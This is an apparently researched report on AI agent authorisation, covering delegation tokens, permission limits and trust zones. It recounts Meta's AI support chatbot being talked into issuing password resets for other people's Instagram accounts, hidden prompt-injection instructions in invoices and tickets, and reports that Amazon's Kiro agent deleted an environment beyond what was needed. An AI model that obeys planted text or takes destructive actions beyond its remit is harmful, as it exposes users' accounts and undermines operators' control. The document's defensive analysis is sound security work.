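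The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which traced the first mention of the method on the messaging service Telegram to late March. If attackers were already using it then, Meta's start date may be too late and its upper-bound count may omit some early victims.

### Did two-factor authentication help?

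The stronger evidence suggests that two-factor authentication protected accounts from the attack. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that an attacker could sign in after a reset only if the owner had not enabled it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed against protected accounts, and they had little reason to understate what it could do. Early reports had said otherwise. SecurityWeek wrote that the attack "inexplicably" got past two-factor authentication, and The Decoder also reported a complete bypass.

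The confusion probably arose because attackers could still trigger a password reset on a protected account. Its owner would receive an alarming message, or find that the old password no longer worked, and reasonably conclude that someone had broken in. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) on 10 June to state that attackers had targeted such accounts with resets but had not compromised them.

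Two-factor authentication very likely protected the accounts that had it from the method Meta described, but one claim suggests otherwise. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for reverse-engineering apps, lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication enabled. The claim deserves some weight because Wong is a knowledgeable witness, but her account could have been hacked another way. The Decoder mentions reports of a further exploit through Facebook's recovery process.

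### What Meta changed

Meta said it disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, removed the faulty code path from production and cancelled the reset links issued through it. The company put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory security check and told the owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix how the tool compared email addresses before relaunching it, and began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

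It is less clear when Meta fixed the problem. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, but Meta told the authorities that it discovered the problem on 31 May. A Meta spokesperson announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts the next day, and Android Authority relays a claim from Telegram users that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying function reachable. That claim conflicts with Meta's letter, and the published accounts include no independent test that settles the matter.

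### Was the AI at fault?

Meta's support system as a whole did not work as intended, because it sent strangers what they needed to get into other people's accounts. Meta wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", which is defensible if "tool" means only the part that holds the conversation.

SecurityWeek called the flaw a classic confused deputy. It fits even Siu and colleagues' narrow definition, because the assistant had access to accounts that the person asking did not. Kiro, by contrast, acted for an engineer whose role included the permission, and nobody has suggested that an outsider influenced it. If the Financial Times is right, that outage is an example of the errors and overreach that an agent can commit without an attacker.

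The Instagram attackers openly made the kind of request the assistant existed to handle, without having to hide an instruction in a document. The Decoder's description of the attack as prompt injection at its core therefore fits less well. As with an impostor's support ticket, the text alone could not show whether the request was honest, but a few lines of ordinary code could have compared the addresses.

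Human staff might not have done much better, since attackers have long talked support staff into giving up accounts. The Next Web disagrees, asserting that a human support agent would have verified the person's identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots, like human support staff, are eager to help and vulnerable to trickery. But a missing check in software can expose more accounts, because it fails in the same way for everyone who finds it. An employee who falls for a story gives away one account and may be more careful the next time.

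### Account recovery is a privileged function

Anyone who can reset an account's password and then sign in gets all of that account's access, but resetting passwords looks like clerical work and organisations often give it to junior staff. The recovery process also has to work for people who lack the usual proof of identity, so it is a second way into the account. If it is easier than the normal sign-in, attackers will use it, and a long password won't stop them.

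As before, Priv(D) is the set of permissions that an agent D holds. If R(D) is the set of accounts it can reset and then enter, what the agent can reach is at least

Priv(D) ∪ ⋃ Priv(a), for every account a in R(D).

If any of those accounts can reset further accounts, their permissions belong in the total too.

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example gives a help-desk agent only one permission, to reset employees' passwords. If one of those employees is the administrator who manages the laptops, and a new password is enough to sign in as her, the agent can reach the command that erases every laptop. So can anyone who deceives the agent. The agent therefore belongs in the control plane, even though it was set up for help-desk work.

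Two-factor authentication takes an account out of R(D) only while the agent cannot also reset the second factor. It seems to have protected Instagram users because the faulty process changed the password but not the second factor. Employees lose phones, however, so someone must be able to replace that factor. If an organisation gives this task to the same agent, the account is back within the agent's reach.

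The Decoder suggests confirming each reset through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified. Meta plans to check addresses against existing account information. Either measure would have stopped the attack as Meta describes it, but neither helps a legitimate owner who has lost access to both the mailbox and the device. Those owners need a slower process that uses other evidence of identity, and the agent should not be able to complete it alone.

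### What incident reports can establish

The Instagram case is enough by itself to show that a failure can occur outside a laboratory, because Meta admitted the failure to state authorities and described its cause. The evidence on Kiro is weaker. Amazon acknowledges the interruption and the overly broad role, but the claim that the agent chose to delete the environment comes from anonymous employees who spoke to one newspaper.

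Several articles about an incident can rely on the same source. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public collection of reported harms involving AI, lists five reports of the outage. Three are news articles that repeat the Financial Times's account, one is Amazon's rebuttal, and one is a blog post, so they are not five independent sources. The entry's date, 15 December 2025, is its editors' approximation. Press accounts also differ on the chronology. A Reuters report in The Standard puts both alleged outages in December, while Jacobs places the one involving Q Developer earlier.

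Disputes about cause affect incident counts. An automated classification in the AI Incident Database entry gives "AI" as the main cause, which Amazon denies. Whether a researcher counts the outage therefore depends on whether they use that label or accept Amazon's account. The database's total is also not a count of agents that misused staff permissions, because it groups similar cases under the first one reported and covers every kind of AI harm, including a photo-labelling error from 2015.

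Publicity also affects which cases are known. The Cost Explorer outage prompted no customer inquiries, according to Amazon, and became widely known only when employees talked to a newspaper two months later. Attackers made the Instagram takeovers visible by defacing famous accounts, and Meta then had to notify state authorities. If an agent damages an internal system and staff quietly restore it from a backup, the incident may never appear in any public record. AI involvement can also draw attention to minor incidents. A 13-hour interruption to a billing tool in one region would probably have received little attention if nobody had mentioned AI.

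Even a complete list of failures would not show how often agents fail, because calculating that rate also requires the number of times they did similar work without trouble. If recorded cases rose from ten to twenty in a year while the use of agents tripled, the failure rate would have fallen by a third. Companies rarely publish how many changes their agents make, so outsiders usually cannot calculate the rate.

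Surveys can measure how often a safeguard is missing. TechTarget cites a January 2026 SonarSource report on a survey of 1,100 developers. Of these, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 per cent always checked AI-assisted code before committing it to the shared codebase. The developers were reporting their own habits, and SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool. Committing code also comes before changing a live system, and a further review may still catch errors in between.

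## How can an agent be given limited authority of its own?

If Kiro ran with its engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported, AWS's systems had no way to allow a change by the engineer but refuse the same change by the agent. To treat the two differently, an organisation has to give the agent its own identity and decide how much of the person's authority that identity carries. This is called delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the agent acts as the person and other systems cannot tell them apart.

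### What the token and the log contain

Suppose the manufacturer's administrator has an agent that installs updates on laptops. With invented details, the agent's token and its entry in the management console's log might look like this:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Person named in the token | Administrator | Administrator |
| Agent named in the token | None | Laptop-update agent |
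| Permissions | Everything her role allows | Install updates |
| Where the token works | Any system that trusts the identity provider | The management console |
| Lifetime | Eight hours | Ten minutes |
| Log entry | Administrator updated laptop 2207 | Laptop-update agent, for administrator, updated laptop 2207 |

A short-lived, narrow token separates the agent from the administrator only if it names the agent. If the company issued the token in the administrator's name alone, the console would record the agent's actions as hers. The security team would then call her about commands she had never seen, and might have to suspend her account to stop the agent. With delegation, the team can disable the agent's identity while she keeps working.

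NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop under her user account also impersonates her, even if she never gives it a password. NIST is concerned about non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. Companies can fix this more easily for their own agents than for their customers' agents. An online shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that signs in with the customer's password.

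A log can name the agent that ran a command without recording whose text led to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, and this delays detection.

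### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard published as RFC 8693 in 2020, sets out how a program can trade one token for another. For the laptop-update agent, an exchange could go as follows:

1. The administrator signs in and asks the agent to install an update. The software around the agent now holds a token that identifies her.
2. The software also obtains proof of the agent's own identity. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, as one way to do this.
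3. The software sends both credentials to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The administrator's is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token". The request also specifies which system the agent wants to use and which permissions it wants there.
4. The server verifies both credentials and applies the company's policy on what this agent may do for this person. It can refuse, or grant less than the software requested.
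5. The server issues a new token. One field, "sub", identifies the administrator, and another, "act", identifies the agent. Further fields give the permissions, the intended system and the expiry time.
6. The software presents the new token to the console, which verifies it, applies its rules and logs both names.

The language model takes no part in the exchange and never needs to see a token, so tokens can be kept out of its context. A cleverly worded prompt can get a model to repeat anything there.

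The standard also allows impersonation. If the software sends only the administrator's token, the server can return one with no "act" field. The agent's limits come from the policy in step 4, which the company has to write itself. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared nine identity standards and related technologies against eight security requirements. They concluded that token exchange records who delegated to whom, but only partly ensures that permissions shrink and does not stop a thief from using a stolen token.

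When one agent passes work to another, the server can nest one "act" field inside another so that the token holds the whole chain. Red Hat shows this with a user called Alice, an agent that summarises documents and a second agent that reviews the summary. Its examples put the agent in "sub" and Alice inside "act", the reverse of the standard's order. A service that expected the standard order could apply the wrong party's permissions, so the issuer and the service must agree on the order.

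### Three limits, with numbers

The policy in step 4 can follow a simple rule:

effective permissions = P ∩ A ∩ T

P is the set of permissions the person holds, A is the set the organisation allows this agent, and T is the set this task needs. The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it is in every set.

Suppose an accounts clerk has 40 permissions. The company limits the agent she uses to 12 permissions, and she holds 10 of them. The other two, changing suppliers' bank details and approving payments, are for senior colleagues who use the same agent. She asks it to match an invoice to an order, which takes three permissions: reading invoices, reading orders and recording a match. All three are among the 10 she holds, so the agent gets only those three.

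If the invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the change fails both because the clerk lacks that permission and because the task does not include it.

Now suppose an administrator with all 900 permissions in the system gives the same agent the same task.

| Limits applied | Clerk's agent | Administrator's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 40 | 900 |
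| Person and agent | 10 | 12 |
| Person, agent and task | 3 | 3 |

The first limit, that an agent can never do more than its user, is a useful guarantee for the clerk's agent but almost worthless for the administrator's, because she holds every permission the agent could have. Her agent ends up with three permissions only because somebody capped the agent and somebody limited the task. Without the task limit, the hidden text could get the bank details changed.

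The number of permissions is also a poor measure of danger. One permission to erase devices can do more harm than 40 to read invoices, and permission to "install software" may cover any program on any laptop. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request more specific permissions. The laptop-update agent could request permission to install one named update on 20 test laptops.

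### Who sets the task limit?

An organisation can set the agent's cap once, when it registers the agent, and review that cap like any other role. But the task limit changes with every request. If the agent sets this limit after reading outside material, an attacker's text in that material can widen it.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several ways to limit an agent's authority. Conseca derives the limit only from context that its designers have marked as trusted. Progent checks each tool call against written rules and requires approval before anyone widens them. Another approach compares the wording of the task with the available permissions and issues a token for the closest match. This saves people from writing a policy for each task, but a poor match can give the agent too much authority or leave it unable to finish.

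The task limit also depends on how the agent plans to do the work. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report. It could process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, although the task itself does not. They propose that an agent should look first for a plan π, good enough for the goal, that satisfies

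A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set already granted. Only if the agent finds no such plan should the system ask to extend the grant or settle for a lesser result.

Kiro shows why this order matters. If the agent planned to delete and recreate the environment, a company that grants whatever the chosen plan requires would have approved the deletion.

### Red Hat's demonstration

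Red Hat built a working version of the first two limits that runs on OpenShift, its platform for running applications. A separate policy engine compares the user's departments with the agent's and allows only what they have in common. The agents hold no tokens and make no access decisions, so developers can deploy the same program twice with different caps.

The demonstration has three users, four agents and five documents. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin, and can open three documents: the quarterly financial report, the admin policies and a summary open to everyone. When he works through an agent limited to Finance and Engineering, he can open only two, because the agent lacks access to Admin. An agent with access to every department still cannot show him the HR guidelines, because he has no right to see them. The policy engine also refuses any request from an agent that is not acting for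 a user.

This shows that an organisation can enforce the rule outside the model, although Red Hat reports no attacks on the system. The system also doesn't limit the agent's access by task, so if Bob asks for a summary of the public document, the agent can still open the financial report. If a user belonged to every department and chose the agent with full access, the rule would remove none of that user's access, as in the administrator's case. The ban on agents without a user would also rule out an agent that responds to overnight server alarms, unless somebody had delegated that work in advance.

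### Short-lived credentials

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires, which may be months later. According to NIST, developers often give agents long-lived keys because it is the fastest way to get a prototype working, and then leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

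Token expiry limits the damage from theft more than the damage from a fault. An agent that sends two commands a second can send 1,200 before a ten-minute token expires. Tying the token to a cryptographic key that the agent's software holds stops a thief from using it during those ten minutes, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which can also use the key.

Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can make new tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used such a key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The account doesn't mention AI, but it shows that short token lifetimes offer little protection once someone else controls the service that issues the tokens. NIST and CISA's final guidance on token theft and forgery, which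 NIST (2026) announced on 15 September, covers protecting signing keys as well as token lifetimes and revocation.

### Rights that can only shrink

Gallo's rule that authority must never grow from one step to the next needs a token that its holder can narrow but not widen. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, achieve this with a chain of codes:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

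HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The issuer keeps the first key secret. Each holder can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "until 10:15", by using the latest code as the key and the restriction as the message to produce the next code. The token carries the list of restrictions but only the final code. To remove a restriction, the recipient would need the previous code, which it cannot calculate. The issuer has the first key, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any change.

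In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the orchestrator could use a macaroon to pass on the missing read-only limit. But the orchestrator would still hold the wider token, so the limit would protect against a hijacked sub-agent but not a hijacked orchestrator.

Shrinking permissions also fails to enforce a limit that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it. The system must check the record and reserve the item in a single step, or both agents could find the item available before either reserves it.

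### Credentials that an intermediary holds

Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and the agent sends it requests. The agent cannot leak the credentials because it never receives them. In one of these systems, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation. The intermediary checks that the request matches this description and then carries out the operation.

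Having an intermediary hold the agent's credentials prevents their theft from the agent and gives the organisation one place to check requests. But a hijacked agent can still request any action the intermediary allows. The intermediary can also become a confused deputy if it has broad access and does not check who the agent is acting for. Because it may hold credentials for many agents, it needs at least as much protection as the most powerful of them.

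### Withdrawing authority during a task

The effect of revoking an agent's authority depends on how far the work has gone. In Zhou and Zhang's account, revocation can block future reads, but the agent may have stored what it read earlier. Revocation cannot recall information that a recipient already has, and a request the agent has submitted may still go ahead unless the service that received it can cancel it.

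Suppose an agent uses the manufacturer's console to queue an order to erase 3,000 laptops, and the security team revokes the agent's token a minute later. The agent can't send any more orders, but every laptop that connects will still be erased. The team also needs a way to empty the queue, and should test it before an emergency.

Some systems continue to accept an agent's authority after it has ended. The Australian guidance describes a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps using the stored result of that check and can make account changes that should have required a new one. The agencies therefore recommend checking identity and permission on each request.

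If an agent places an order and the request times out, nobody knows whether the purchase went through. Revoking the agent's authority prevents another attempt but leaves the first one unresolved. An ordinary program would usually repeat the request with the same reference number so that the service can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan, split the order or switch to another tool, and then the reference numbers no longer match.

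### Harmful use of a right that the agent should have

The most serious gap is that, even when all of these controls work, an agent can do harm with the permissions it was meant to have. An agent that is allowed to install updates can install a faulty one on every laptop its grant covers. A separate identity and a ten-minute token would not have protected the Instagram accounts either, because Meta had intended its support assistant to have the right it used.

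Some systems examine the details of an action. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of outside data and tracks where each value came from. ToolFence also checks the source of sensitive values before it permits a tool call. A payment system built this way could refuse to send money to an account number that appeared only in an email. But genuine suppliers also send their account numbers by email, so the company would still need a trusted list of suppliers or a person to check.

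NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may get around them by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it comes across. The three-part rule restricts only the token the company issued. If an administrator's password is in a file the agent can read, the agent effectively has the administrator's permissions too, whatever the policy engine calculates.

### What six cyber agencies ask for

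*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, appeared on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026) announced it together with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice on identity is specific:

- Developers should build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.
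- The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it.
- Agents should receive only the permissions their task requires. For high-impact actions, they should receive credentials at the moment of use and prove their identity again before every privileged call.
- A central service outside the agent should decide on each request.
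- Agents should not change their own permissions. They should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.
- Agents should have no write access to logs.

The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check can expose a tampered program, but a prompt injection changes only the text that the program reads, so an agent hijacked this way would still pass.

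The guidance lists recommended practices but does not measure how much each one helps or rank them for organisations that cannot adopt them all. The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are immature and may miss critical problems. This is part of the reason they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, even with these controls in place.

### NIST's unfinished project

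In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and invited comments until 2 April. NIST asked, for example, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The project would cover agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

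Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, said the project had received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured extending existing standards to cover agents than creating new ones. NIST has since decided to cover consumers' agents as well.

The centre running the project has published a summary of the comments. On its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the status is still "Soliciting Comments", and the centre now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026.)

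*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practice guide, so organisations deploying agents now have no tested design from NIST to copy.

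### How far do products comply?

Dantuluri and Sundi looked at three popular software frameworks for building agents, and at the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They assumed that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and asked whether the default settings would stop the agent from misusing its authority or gaining more, stop a thief from reusing its token, and contain a compromised sub-agent.

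The three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, stopped none of these attacks and met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP did somewhat better because its rules call for short-lived tokens and tie each token to one server, which partly prevents reuse elsewhere. However, the rules do not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. The paper's two assessments of MCP differ on key rotation, revocation and audit logs, so its exact score is uncertain.

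Dantuluri and Sundi also assessed the frameworks in different ways. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a live model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own controls. The results therefore describe what a developer gets without extra work, and a finished product built on LangGraph could be much safer. The paper's findings about defaults have some independent support from an audit it cites, in which Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found that LangGraph and two other toolkits do not by default check the concrete values in each call before running it.

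Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover and checks every call. They ran 2,000 simulated delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with an ordinary shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

The average of 1.5 is the size of the tasks that the simulation delegated, so it shows that the broker enforced its limits but is little evidence of how narrow real tasks can be. In another test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Random forgeries have practically no chance against this kind of signature, so this test mainly checks for programming errors. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, as the design predicts. The timing result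 may be more useful. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, far less than a model takes to respond, so speed is a weak reason to leave the checks out.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test. They also had not yet tried it with a live model or inside any of the frameworks. They claim the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but it only stops a hijacked agent from going beyond its grant. A harmful action within the grant would still succeed.

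Evidence from live systems is consistent with the review of defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by H. Zhou and colleagues (2026) of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one authentication flaw. A server that does not verify who is calling cannot apply different limits to a person and an agent. However, some of the servers without authentication may offer only harmless public information, so the percentage does not show how many put anything valuable at risk.

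Zhou and Zhang identify a weakness that can remain even when every component works correctly. For example, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this accurately, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept that token and deliver the summary to Bob as well. To prevent this, the tokens and checks would have to allow, in practice, only what the user approved. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should come with a description of its possible effects, including where it sends data, so that software can check this. Someone would have to keep these descriptions up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to a new service without any change to its name or inputs.

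Tests of agents can easily miss such gaps, because an agent may hold far more authority than it needs and complete every test without using the excess. Zhou and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to measure what an agent could have done as well as what it did. They also want benchmarks to change conditions during a task by withdrawing permissions, delaying replies and having several agents act at once. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. AgentDojo measures whether attacks succeed and whether the agent still completes its work, and ToolPrivBench tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

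## How do separate zones keep a compromised agent away from administrators?

A narrow, short-lived token limits what an agent can do directly, but the systems it changes may control others. The help-desk agent, for example, could reach every laptop by resetting one administrator's password. Organisations try to prevent this by dividing their systems into trust zones, which are sets of systems and accounts that share one level of trust and can control one another. The boundaries should stop anyone in a less trusted zone from gaining control of a more trusted one.

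### Counting what an agent can reach

Zones are easiest to understand as a graph. Each account or system is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever takes over the first can also control the second. The blast radius of a point is everything reachable from it by following any number of arrows.

Suppose the manufacturer has an operations agent that repairs faults in internal applications. The graph has four arrows:

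1. Operations agent → deployment pipeline. The pipeline builds software and installs it on the company's servers. The agent can edit the scripts that the pipeline runs.
2. Deployment pipeline → directory synchronisation server. This server copies accounts and passwords from the directory on the company's own network to its cloud identity provider. The pipeline installs the server's updates.
3. Directory synchronisation server → directory administrator. The administrator's account is one of those the server copies, so anyone who controls the server can replace her password.
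4. Directory administrator → backup console. She can give any account access to the console, which can delete backups.

The company gave the agent access only to the pipeline, but the agent can reach all four of the other points. Each arrow had a sensible purpose when somebody created it. If staff update the synchronisation server separately, the second arrow disappears and the agent can reach only one of the other points.

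| Arrow removed | What the agent still reaches | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pipeline, synchronisation server, directory administrator, backup console | 4 |
| Agent → pipeline | Nothing | 0 |
| Pipeline → synchronisation server | Pipeline | 1 |
| Synchronisation server → administrator | Pipeline, synchronisation server | 2 |
| Administrator → backup console | Pipeline, synchronisation server, directory administrator | 3 |

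Removing the arrow to the pipeline gives the lowest count, but the agent could then no longer do its job. Removing the arrow to the backup console reduces the count least, but it is the only change in the table that protects the backups from an intruder who obtains the administrator's account some other way. That protection is the reason for using separate backup accounts.

The count treats every arrow as certain to work. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) instead weights each network service by how useful it is to an intruder, then calculates the probability that a compromise of one machine spreads to another within K steps. The average of these probabilities over all pairs of machines measures how easily an intruder can move around, and a related figure estimates the percentage of machines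 lost in an average attack.

Probability matters most at the step where an attacker takes over the agent. If a planted instruction has a 2 per cent chance of hijacking the operations agent and the four arrows always work, the attacker has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the backups. The length of the chain adds no protection, because each system does what its owners configured it to do.

### The same route in a real attack

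Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack that followed the last two arrows of the example, though the account mentions no AI. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from organisations. The target in this attack was a large company whose subsidiaries each had their own directory.

The group already had administrator rights in one local directory and had taken over a synchronisation server. It tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but the company's sign-in rules and two-factor authentication stopped it. The group then moved through the subsidiaries' directories to another synchronisation server, which served a different tenant (an organisation's separate area within a cloud service). In that tenant it found a non-human account that had no second factor registered and held the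 Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole tenant.

The group reset this account's password in the local directory, and the server copied the new password to the cloud. After signing in, the group registered its own second factor. It still needed a device that met the company's rules, and tried several machines before it found one.

Once it controlled the tenant, the group copied the company's data and began deleting the originals and the backups. Locks and immutability policies blocked some deletions, but the group had enough authority to remove several of these protections and keep deleting. Where a policy survived, the group encrypted the data and deleted the key. Microsoft says customers can recover such a key for 90 days by default.

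Microsoft advises keeping Global Administrator accounts only in the cloud, with no ties to the local directory. This would close the path from the synchronisation server to the administrator, because the server would have no administrator's password to overwrite. Microsoft has also restricted the role that synchronisation accounts hold.

### From tiers to planes

Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* separates administrators by what they manage. Tier 0 covers the directory and the identities in it, tier 1 covers company servers and applications, and tier 2 covers users' workstations. Directory administrators may not sign in to tier 1 or tier 2 machines, and server administrators may not sign in to workstations. Someone who manages both the directory and ordinary servers gets a separate account for each.

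The most trusted staff are barred from the least important machines because signing in can expose an account's credentials to whoever controls the machine. In the graph, each sign-in adds an arrow from the machine to the account. A directory administrator who signs in to a colleague's infected laptop to fix the printer has connected tier 2 to tier 0.

Microsoft now recommends this model only for certain isolated directories. The tiers were designed for Windows networks on a company's own premises, and fitted poorly with cloud services, outside partners and programs that call one another. Their replacement, the Microsoft enterprise access model, kept the purpose and redrew the zones:

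| Tier model | Enterprise access model |
|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane, widened to cover all access control, including network controls |
| Tier 1 | Management plane for company-wide IT, and data and workload plane for individual applications |
| Tier 2 | Access by users and by programs, with agents added in the current version |

The main rule is that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, whether through an attack or by misusing a legitimate process.

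### The clean source principle

The same rule applies to individual systems. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls it the clean source principle: a system is only as trustworthy as whatever controls it. If t(u) is the trust level of a point u, every arrow u → v must satisfy

t(u) ≥ t(v)

Along a path v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ, this gives t(v₀) ≥ t(v₁) ≥ … ≥ t(vₙ), so trust never rises along the path. If every arrow in the company satisfies the rule, an agent at level 1 cannot reach an administrator at level 3, however many steps an attacker takes.

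Suppose the agent and the pipeline in the example are at level 1 and the other three points are at level 3. Only the arrow from the pipeline to the synchronisation server breaks the rule. Raising the pipeline to level 3, with stricter sign-in and better monitoring, would make the arrow from the agent to the pipeline break the rule instead. The company has to remove one of these two arrows or trust the agent as much as it trusts its directory administrator.

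Real companies have many thousands of such control relationships, some of them circular. Microsoft recommends addressing the most important ones first. It makes an exception to the principle by letting staff and partners use unmanaged devices for ordinary work, but not for administration.

Security products can break the principle too. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026), a post on a Microsoft security blog, describes an intruder who got from a help-desk workstation to control of a company's whole directory in under four hours. The intruder used the company's privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and opens sessions for them. The post does not mention AI.

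The post attributes such cases to where companies place the server. If it sits among ordinary servers, the staff who administer those servers can control it. An intruder with one of their accounts can wait for a directory administrator to open a session and then steal that administrator's credentials. The server therefore belongs in the same zone as the most powerful system it can access, and so does an intermediary that holds agents' credentials.

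### Where agents belong

Microsoft places agents alongside users and applications in its general access pathways, which replaced tier 2. This suits an agent that answers questions about holiday policy, but one that installs software on several thousand laptops does management-plane work, even if it is classified under general access.

The clean source principle requires everything that controls the laptop-update agent to be as trustworthy as the laptops' management system. This is hard because text can control an agent. If the agent might follow instructions in a support ticket, the ticket's author counts as controlling it. An agent that reads strangers' text and holds management-plane permissions therefore breaks the principle, unless something outside the model prevents that text from causing the agent to use those permissions.

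The company could have one agent read tickets and another install updates. If the ticket-reading agent passes on free text, though, that text can include a malicious instruction. The agents should exchange only limited data, such as a laptop's number and an update chosen from an approved list. A hijacked ticket agent could still request the wrong update for a laptop, but it could not ask for the laptop to be erased.

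Microsoft enforces part of this separation in Entra ID, its identity provider, by barring agents from the Global Administrator role and several other powerful roles, because such powers assume "a human administrator with careful intent". It still lets agents hold the Azure DevOps Administrator, Directory Synchronization Accounts and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator roles, whose names match three of the points in the worked example. A role's name is a poor guide to its powers, so an organisation should check what each role can do before assuming that it is safe for an agent.

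Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested a similar block on individual permissions. The researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass classed six of the allowed permissions as dangerous or relevant to tier 0. For example, Entra blocked a permission to manage all applications but allowed a similar one that can still add sign-in credentials to them.

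The total of 944 overstates the risk, because many of these permissions may be harmless and an organisation still has to grant them. The six dangerous ones matter more, because they can bring an agent close to control-plane power without a forbidden role. The research took about two weeks and covered a product that was changing quickly, so Microsoft may since have changed the list.

### Who configures the agents?

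In Entra, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials that a group of agents signs in with, while each agent holds its own permissions. Someone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore sign in as any of its agents. Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who could change these objects. A blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could carry out every action tested on it. An agent's human sponsor could add other sponsors but had no other technical control in these tests.

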